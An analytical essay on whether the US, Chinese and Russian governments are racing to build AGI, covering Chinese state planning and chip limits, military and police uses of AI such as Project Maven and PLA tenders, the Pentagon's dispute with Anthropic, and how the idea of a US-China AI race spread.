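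DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 gave Beijing an obvious opportunity to do more. Within weeks, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Believer called this serious state recognition. The Skeptic answered that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had better seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's subsequent plans for the year contained more about AI in phones and computers but nothing about AGI.

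Later evidence supports the Skeptic. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that Chinese leaders have pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and the training kept failing. Beijing put its own chip industry ahead of faster AI progress, as it did with its restrictions on Nvidia's H200.

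Officials have also made companies wait before releasing models. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months to open it to the general public, until the internet regulator had written rules for generative AI and approved the product. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this as evidence that Beijing will slow AI down to keep control of it. The evidence is only moderately strong, because these rules, like the US restrictions of summer 2026, delay releases rather than training.

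The founders of China's AI companies often sound much more like American executives than Chinese planners. Liang has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He has also given a commercial reason: wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry on Earth. But Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that the most powerful AI is still far from AGI, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI has backed away from building foundation models.

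On this evidence, anyone in China who is racing to build AGI is more likely to be a company leader than a government official. That supports the claim that company leaders drive the race, but weakens the claim that only American companies are in it. Chinese founders have less money and fewer chips than their American counterparts. Liang complained that Chinese investors want quick returns and hesitate to support real innovation.

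The government influences these companies mostly through incentives. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, writes that the state makes it cheaper for firms to do what it wants, rather than ordering them to build particular models. Zhipu, for instance, adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the five-year plan was final, because compatibility with Chinese hardware helps a company win public contracts. Costigan thinks companies understand that they may talk about AGI, but that chasing it must not become China's only approach to AI. Under this arrangement, Beijing could also benefit if a company succeeded, without having bet on that success.

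### Chip shortages and secret programmes

China's restraint on AGI may come from necessity. US export controls have made the best chips scarce in China since October 2022, and a government that can't build a cluster of 100,000 chips has good reason to talk about applications instead. On this explanation, China would build such clusters if it had the chips.

Brookings attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to chip export controls and a lack of money, and partly to policy. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks the controls explain much of the five-year plan's chapter on computing. The planners want to create a national network that sends work to underused data centres, reduce wasteful local projects, and expand the use of shared cloud services. All three would get more out of the chips China already has.

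But a shortage can't explain how China used those chips. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the country added more than 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000. But they went to many small data centres, some of which stood partly idle. Many of the chips were weaker than Nvidia's best, and linking them into one large cluster would have been difficult. Still, a government racing to AGI with too few chips would have more reason to concentrate them than one with plenty. Sharing work among distant data centres, as in Schaefer's national network, is useful for serving many customers, but training a frontier model usually requires a great many chips close together.

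Chinese buyers could get Nvidia's best chips until October 2022, and Beijing had a national AI strategy and plenty of money. It still put most of its effort into uses such as facial recognition, self-driving cars and industrial automation. This is only limited evidence that AGI was not a priority. Until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, few people anywhere believed that very large models were the way to AGI, and no Western government was building huge clusters for them either.

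Beijing's response to the H200 is better evidence because it came later, when the chips' purpose was widely known. Arcesati describes a strategy of allowing some foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei and others catch up. Shortages therefore explain part of China's restraint, but Beijing's own choices made them worse.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a government that wanted to surprise the United States with AGI would not announce it in a five-year plan, and China developed its atomic bomb in secret. In a milder version of this argument, The Believer suspects that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang only wanted to avoid frightening American policymakers when he said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition" in AI.

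Public plans are poor evidence against a secret programme, because they exist to tell thousands of officials, banks and companies what to do, and a secret programme wouldn't need most of them. It would need chips, electricity and some of the country's best researchers. Hiding all of these would be hard for a programme on the scale of the American frontier, especially in China, where chips are scarce and companies would notice that their supplies had gone elsewhere. A smaller programme, or one inside an existing company's data centres, could escape notice. Nobody can disprove the existence of a perfectly hidden programme, but that possibility alone isn't a reason to believe in one.

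For now, the documents and the government's conduct are consistent with a government that wants AGI eventually and funds several lines of research that might lead to it, but has not prioritized it over making chips domestically or controlling what companies release. The evidence is better for 2025 and early 2026 than for the past few months. The Qiushi essay may be a sign that leaders' views are changing. If so, changes in funding and chip allocation could take a year or more to follow.

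### Evidence that would change the verdict

ChinaTalk proposed a test at the end of its debate. China might be starting to race if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically and also changed their tone in public. Requiring both makes sense, since they could change their tone without acting on it, and large data centres also have ordinary commercial uses.

If the government moves from studying the ultra-large clusters in the five-year plan to building them, and gives most of the capacity to one or two developers for training, that would be strong evidence of racing. If it rents the capacity out to hospitals, factories and small businesses, it is still pursuing diffusion. Letting DeepSeek or Moonshot buy as many foreign chips as they can get would be even stronger evidence of racing, because Beijing would be giving up some self-reliance for speed. So would an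 order to stop publishing the weights of the best Chinese models, since a government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to let its companies give their progress away.

The next government work report is due in March 2027. If it mentions 通用人工智能 (AGI), that would suggest officials have begun to consider AGI urgent, especially if they define it by comparison with human ability and list it among the technologies that deserve "extraordinary measures".

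## What armies and police forces use AI for in the United States, China and Russia

Soldiers and police officers mostly use AI for narrow tasks, such as finding vehicles in aerial video or matching a face to a photograph. That fits the common view that governments want surveillance and weapons rather than AGI. But general models now do some of these tasks, most clearly in one of the Pentagon's best-known AI projects.

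### Maven, drones and the laboratories' contracts

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the volume of drone video. The first software had a narrow use, which was to pick out objects such as vehicles and buildings. Google worked on the project, but after thousands of its employees signed a protest, it announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Palantir later became the main contractor, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion.

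Maven now combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers choose targets, and by early 2026 it also used Claude. According to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, Maven helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours when the United States attacked Iran in February 2026. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. In an earlier test, a cell of 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

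Most of the money still goes to hardware. In its budget request for 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomy a separate category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, and only about $200 million was for AI and automation technology itself. In November 2026 the Pentagon reported that it had invested more than $6 billion in unmanned systems over the past year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. Its forces in the Middle East received more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and about 1,300 attack drones. Many drones need a human pilot or fly to fixed coordinates, so drone budgets overstate military spending on AI.

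Hegseth wants to put these efforts under one four-star commander. He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that it should exist by next October. The plan includes $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, according to the Russian news site NewsInfo, but the money depends on a budget bill that seems to have stalled. Even if Congress approves the money, the command will run drones, and nothing in the plan requires a more general AI than the Pentagon can buy today.

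The Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers are small compared with its 2026 budget request for autonomy. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If all four had received the full amount in a single year, the total of $800 million would have been about 6% of that request. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used a lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the contracts provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

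Officials may value general models highly despite the low price. The thousandth drone costs about as much to build as the hundredth, whereas a company has already paid to train its model by the time an army starts using it. The contracts are still evidence against the idea that the Pentagon is funding the race, because OpenAI's compute for 2026 costs about 250 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

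American police forces have made similar use of AI on a smaller scale. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that federal law enforcement staff had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches before their agencies required any training. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a system to track migrants. Some local police officers have started using Draft One, a product from the Taser maker Axon that uses a general-purpose OpenAI model to turn body camera audio into a first draft of a report.

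### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they have had versions that Anthropic built for them. The Pentagon's terms allowed some things that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

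In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for objecting to the use of AI in domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, but thought current models were too unreliable to power them. He said the Pentagon had turned down his offer to work on the problem together.

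Officials argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Officials were also alarmed when an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation, though Amodei later told them he had no objection to it. In January Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. In his memo he also accepted some risk from the models themselves, writing that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", as The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* reports.

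On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two restrictions. Amodei refused, and pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

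Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers of compute, also work for the military. The ban as Hegseth worded it would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of their biggest customers. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But for a few days, a cabinet secretary had claimed the power to cut off a leading AI developer's access to chips over a disagreement about contract terms. A government would be very unlikely to do that if it thought the country was in a close race to AGI and needed every good developer it had.

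Anthropic's competitors took its place. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that an official had described one of them as already "ok" with all lawful use at any level of classification, and that a source identified it as xAI. OpenAI reached a deal on the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company runs its models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety software in place, and has engineers with security clearances monitoring the work. OpenAI also said it had told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

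The contract is weaker than that list suggests. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but not a person's approval for each strike. A commander can meet that requirement by deciding when and where to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance misleading at best. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data the government has bought, one of Amodei's main worries. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need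 a separate agreement.

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon, to use their AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had published no meaningful information about any limits in the agreements. Anthropic's refusal thus lost the company a customer and delayed the Pentagon by some months at most, because other companies supplied AI instead. Rivals would likewise carry on if one company paused development alone.

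The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that on 4 March Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat in a memo. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that officials could reasonably fear it would add more, whatever its motives. Lin had stressed that Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Both points can be true, because the majority was discussing future models and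 Lin was discussing models already in use.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own work and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude. Officials planned to move all classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on television the day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He also complained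 that it prohibits battlefield management and weapons development, which would go further than the two restrictions Anthropic describes. Relations with the rest of the government are better, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that White House officials met Anthropic and five other companies on 3 December to discuss an accord on safety controls.

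The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is weaker evidence than it seems that governments want AI for surveillance and weapons. According to OpenAI, officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. They may have been fighting mainly for the principle that no supplier gets a veto. The dispute is better evidence that the Pentagon cared more about control than about having the best model. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that one official admitted Claude would be difficult to replace because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work. The Pentagon gave it up anyway.

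### China's army and its surveillance market

The best public evidence on what China's army buys comes from its own tenders. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Fedasiuk, Melcher and Murphy searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Drones and other autonomous vehicles were the largest group. Much of the rest was for reconnaissance, maintenance and logistics, or electronic warfare. The researchers estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military was at the time.

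These uses are narrow, but the sample dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, when nobody was selling armies a general model. The records also leave out secret contracts. A newer study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 AI contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two of these contracts, about three-quarters were firms or institutes outside the traditional defence sector, with no declared state ownership. Like the Pentagon, the PLA gets much of its AI from suppliers that also have civilian customers.

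General models have since reached the PLA too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. This is the developers' own claim, and the assessments could still be poor. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted Llama, Meta's freely available model, into a tool for analysing intelligence. Because anyone can download such models, the PLA can use them without funding the company that trained them or asking its permission.

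In China, police demand for AI is larger and older than military demand. Hikvision, the biggest maker of surveillance cameras, had revenue of about 92 billion yuan ($13 billion) in 2024, though that includes exports and many ordinary cameras. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared almost 3 million Chinese government contracts with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. The companies that won these contracts then released about 50% more software products over the next two years, including products for civilian customers. On this evidence, the Chinese state did speed up AI development, but only in one narrow branch.

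Some of those companies have since turned to generative AI. SenseTime became known for facial recognition, but by 2024 it was getting 64% of its revenue from generative AI. Police customers may be turning to it too. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help design systems for monitoring social media. However, China's strongest frontier developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, started with private funding, so surveillance money explains little about them.

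### Russia

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told students in a televised lesson on the first day of the school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He went on to say that nobody should have a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge, as it does with nuclear technology. Writers often quote the first remark as proof that states are racing, but seldom include the rest. Putin's government did not adopt a national AI strategy until two years later.

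Russia's AI strategy, published in October 2019, was more explicit about AGI than anything China's central government had published by then. Its aims for basic research included "universal (strong)" AI that can think and solve varied problems as a person does. Official wording is not good evidence of racing, because it would have made Russia look like a more serious competitor than China.

Putin revised Russia's AI strategy in February 2024. The new version sets targets for 2030, including 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022, and 95% of priority industries ready for AI, up from 12%. It also aims to raise the total capacity of the country's supercomputers from 0.073 to 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second. Depending on the precision of the calculations, 1 exaflop would take between about 1,000 and 15,000 H100 chips. Even 15,000 is less than 1% of what Epoch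 AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Sanctions are one reason Russia's plans are so modest. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022. The year before, Yandex, the country's largest internet company, had built Russia's fastest supercomputer with fewer than 1,600 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Russian buyers still get chips through middlemen. Bloomberg found that an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, which can hold about 8,900 top-end chips in total. xAI's Colossus has more than 20 times as many. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the US had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries combined.

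Russia has lost engineers as well as chips. After the invasion of Ukraine, Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept some operations abroad, including an AI cloud division. The parent company, now called Nebius, agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing capacity worth more than $17 billion. Some of Russia's best engineers are therefore helping to speed up frontier AI for American customers.

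Russia's models are respectable but depend on work done abroad. In November 2025 the state-controlled bank Sber published a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Sber trained it from scratch, but used an architecture like DeepSeek's. Yandex started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen, a model that Alibaba gives away. Also in November, Putin said at a conference that Russia must not depend on foreign models, because they influence how people see the world. He seems to want an AI that speaks Russian and that Moscow controls, and Russia does not need to be first to build one.

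Jamming at the front in Ukraine often breaks the link between a drone and its pilot, so both the Russian and Ukrainian armies are equipping drones to finish an attack by themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a captured Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets without a pilot. It ran on a small Nvidia computer mounted in a Chinese module. Ukraine has more than 200 companies making AI drones, according to Späth, and in April 2026 its army took an enemy position using only unmanned machines. These weapons require cheap programs that can recognise a tank and fit on a small chip, not AGI.

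Russian police use AI against the government's opponents. Moscow has more than 200,000 surveillance cameras, many connected to facial recognition software. Reuters examined more than 2,000 court cases in 2023 and found that the system had helped police detain hundreds of protesters. In one case, police used it to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had ridden the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of another protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

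Russia is not meaningfully in the AGI race. It lacks the chips to train a frontier model and would still lack them if it met its own targets, so its companies build on what American and Chinese developers publish. A secret programme would face the same shortage. Späth argues that only the United States and China are competing to be first in AI, and that other states can get good enough capabilities from open models, which have tended to catch up with the frontier within months. Russia fits this argument because it uses AI to fight a large war and watch its capital, though it leads in no part of the technology. Putin's remark about ruling the world is evidence of how politicians talk about AI.

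### When a general model does the narrow job

Most of the AI that all three states buy is narrow, as people who blame company leaders for the race would expect. But a government that badly wanted AGI would also buy drones and cameras, because it has to police its borders and catch criminals now, and AGI is not yet available. Procurement records are therefore weak evidence that governments are indifferent to AGI, and better evidence of what officials think they need now.

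The needs of armies and police forces are changing, as Maven's history illustrates. In 2017 an analyst wanted software that could find a truck in a video, while an analyst in 2026 wants to know why the truck is there, who owns the building next to it and what might happen after a strike. One general model can help with all of these questions. The Pentagon wanted faster targeting and never had to decide that it wanted general AI, because the best tool for some of the work turned out to be a model that companies had also sold to programmers and students.

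Cyber operations are likely to give states the strongest reason to want the newest models. An office can summarise reports with last year's model, but an agency that defends networks may miss flaws that an attacker with a better model can find. In May 2026 Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and fixing such flaws, even though the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude at the time. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos despite the ban. If a rival state has a comparable model, being slightly behind is a real weakness, so even officials who have never thought about AGI have a reason to want the next frontier model soon.

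Frontier models are too large to run on a small drone, which is why OpenAI considers its cloud-only rule a safeguard against autonomous weapons. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put any frontier model inside such a weapon. xAI was the only frontier developer to make a full bid in the Pentagon's contest for drone software. OpenAI offered only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions. For now, frontier models are changing work most in offices and command centres, where connections are good and much of the work is reading and writing.

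An army can also need good models without racing to build AGI. Officials accepted competitors' models that one of their colleagues had called second best rather than live with Anthropic's two restrictions. They would not have done so if they had believed that the newest model always wins. Armies have also mostly adapted models that companies trained at their own expense, as with the US military's new "military-tuned" models and the Chinese systems based on DeepSeek. It would be new for an army to commission its own frontier training run or pay a developer to finish one sooner.

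## Who spread the idea of a race with China

American company leaders and officials have both described AI as a race with China since about 2017. If the companies persuaded officials to see it that way, company leaders are partly responsible even for the government's efforts to speed up AI, but if officials would have believed it anyway, the companies were mostly telling them what they wanted to hear.

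*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the idea of an AI race with China from 2017 to 2025. It concludes that the tech industry used the idea to promote a wide range of policies, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu, a journalist, had already reported many of the findings in a Transformer article about how Silicon Valley sold Washington the idea of an AI race, drawing on testimony to Congress, company submissions, advertisements, political donations, interviews and other reporters' work.

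Liu also discloses some awkward ties. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, whose founder joined Anthropic in 2025. It also funds the journalism centre where Liu works, and Hashim edits Transformer. The foundation focuses on global catastrophic risks, and people who worry about those risks have a reason to discredit the race story, since it is the usual argument against slowing AI development. But Liu also names the foundation among the funders behind the Biden administration's thinking on China.

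A bigger problem is that anyone who looks for examples of companies invoking a race with China will find them, but those examples don't prove that officials got the idea from companies.

### How companies used the story

Both companies and a think tank spread the idea of a race with China in its first year. According to Liu, American fears of losing began in the summer of 2017, when China's State Council published its AI plan. Soon after, the defence contractor and consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic comparing the contest with the space race.

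Altman also pitched OpenAI to US intelligence officials in 2017. According to The New Yorker, he warned them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In their emails that year, OpenAI's founders counted Google's chips and hardly mentioned China, which is good evidence that Altman chose which rival to name to suit his audience. The pitch didn't work, and OpenAI got billions of dollars from Microsoft instead.

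In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. The senators had summoned him after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier, he had still hoped to bring Facebook back to China.

Military suppliers asked for contracts rather than lighter regulation. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. The suppliers probably contributed to this increase, but the Pentagon already considered AI useful and had started Project Maven for its own reasons before Wang testified.

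The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in a 2023 essay. Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* points out that three of the five points in the plan he proposed amounted to not regulating AI. The following year his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Visitors to the website read that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said he objected because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. That objection is unrelated to China, so the campaign's argument may not have been the reason for the veto.

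OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited it in support of every proposal. Some proposals, such as building data centres faster, have a plausible connection to a race. The connection is strained for others, such as relaxing copyright limits on training data, which were at issue in several lawsuits against OpenAI.

The same argument has since entered election campaigns. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs for state politics and also funds the American Edge Project, which ran television advertisements about the race. *China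 becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group with tech backers paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

In 2025, industry groups failed to persuade Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. According to Homeland Security News Wire, a trade group's leader called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. Senators voted almost unanimously to remove the ban from Trump's budget bill, and Congress later declined to put it in the defence act (Waldenberg, Gold and Duffy, 2025, *Trump signs executive order blocking states from enforcing their own regulations*). Many of those senators talk about beating China themselves, but they evidently didn't think that required giving up state laws on AI.

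The industry then got part of what it wanted from Trump, who already agreed with the argument that had failed to persuade the Senate. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. He said there would be "only one winner", probably the United States or China, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*.

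### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026, a phone call changed President Trump's decision on an AI executive order within hours. A White House team had negotiated the order after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials because it could find and exploit flaws in software. Under the draft, companies could give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. The draft was voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the arrangement, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

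David Sacks had stepped down as AI czar in March but still co-chaired a White House advisory council on technology. Officials briefed him on the draft AI safety order, and he indicated that he could accept it. Late on 20 May he began to object that a future administration might make the reviews compulsory, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The next morning he phoned Trump, without warning White House staff, and argued that the order would slow innovation and hurt the US in its race with China. Trump called off the signing that day, while some of the executives he had invited were already on their way, and gave reporters much the same reason.

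Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are less certain. The Washington Post reported that they too had called Trump and helped to persuade him. Musk replied that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. According to one of the Post's sources, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, Trump decided to postpone after talking to Sacks and others, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon, and then told his staff that the order could not go ahead. This sequence might explain the disagreement, since the two men would have confirmed a decision that Trump had already made.

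Sacks also had sympathisers inside the government. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* mentions officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff who wanted faster AI development. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were on the other side, fearing that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt banks. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June at their urging, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

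The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The White House never published the May draft, but it leaked. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions and lists only two notable differences, the shorter review and a formal role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, who was Vance's counsel before he joined BGR, judged that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

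Sacks therefore delayed the order by 12 days and may have helped to shorten the reviews, even though he was no longer the AI czar. But he didn't change the government's direction. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models, which was far more drastic than anything in the draft Sacks had opposed.

Company leaders had more success later in the summer, apparently without using the argument about China. Hassabis had suggested an industry-funded body to set safety standards, like the one that oversees US stockbrokers. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told Trump about their objections, and he did not agree to create it. They reportedly worried about who would choose its members and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports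 that Zuckerberg also helped to shape a White House pledge by AI companies in September. Unlike other lobbyists, these leaders can call Trump directly, and White House officials have complained that this stops them from building a consensus.

Money may help tech leaders keep that access. Brockman and his wife have given $25 million to Trump or organisations close to him, and Huang contributed to the new White House ballroom. Some officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. When he was czar, ethics rules required his venture firm to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. His objections to regulation may still be sincere, because investors tend to put money into things they believe in.

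### What officials believed already

American officials had good reasons to worry about China without any company's prompting. In the 2017 plan, which anyone in the Pentagon could read, the State Council told officials to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI (quoted in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Trump's first administration was also turning against China over trade and telecommunications at the time, and AI easily became part of that dispute.

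*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes the story largely to state actors and policy commentators, who came to see AI as a national security matter because it has both civilian and military uses. Companies and defence contractors profit from that view, but on this account they didn't originate it. Triolo likewise describes policymakers and most think tanks in Washington as captive to a winner-takes-all view.

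Politicians in both parties also use the idea of a race with China for their own purposes. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Liu. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". It would be hard to tell from the transcript whether he was persuading the senators or they were persuading him.

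But most of this worry was about a general technological lead. The 2017 plan gave American officials no reason to think that China was about to build AGI, or that the first country to build it would permanently dominate the rest. Researchers, philanthropists and company leaders brought those ideas to Washington, mainly after ChatGPT's release.

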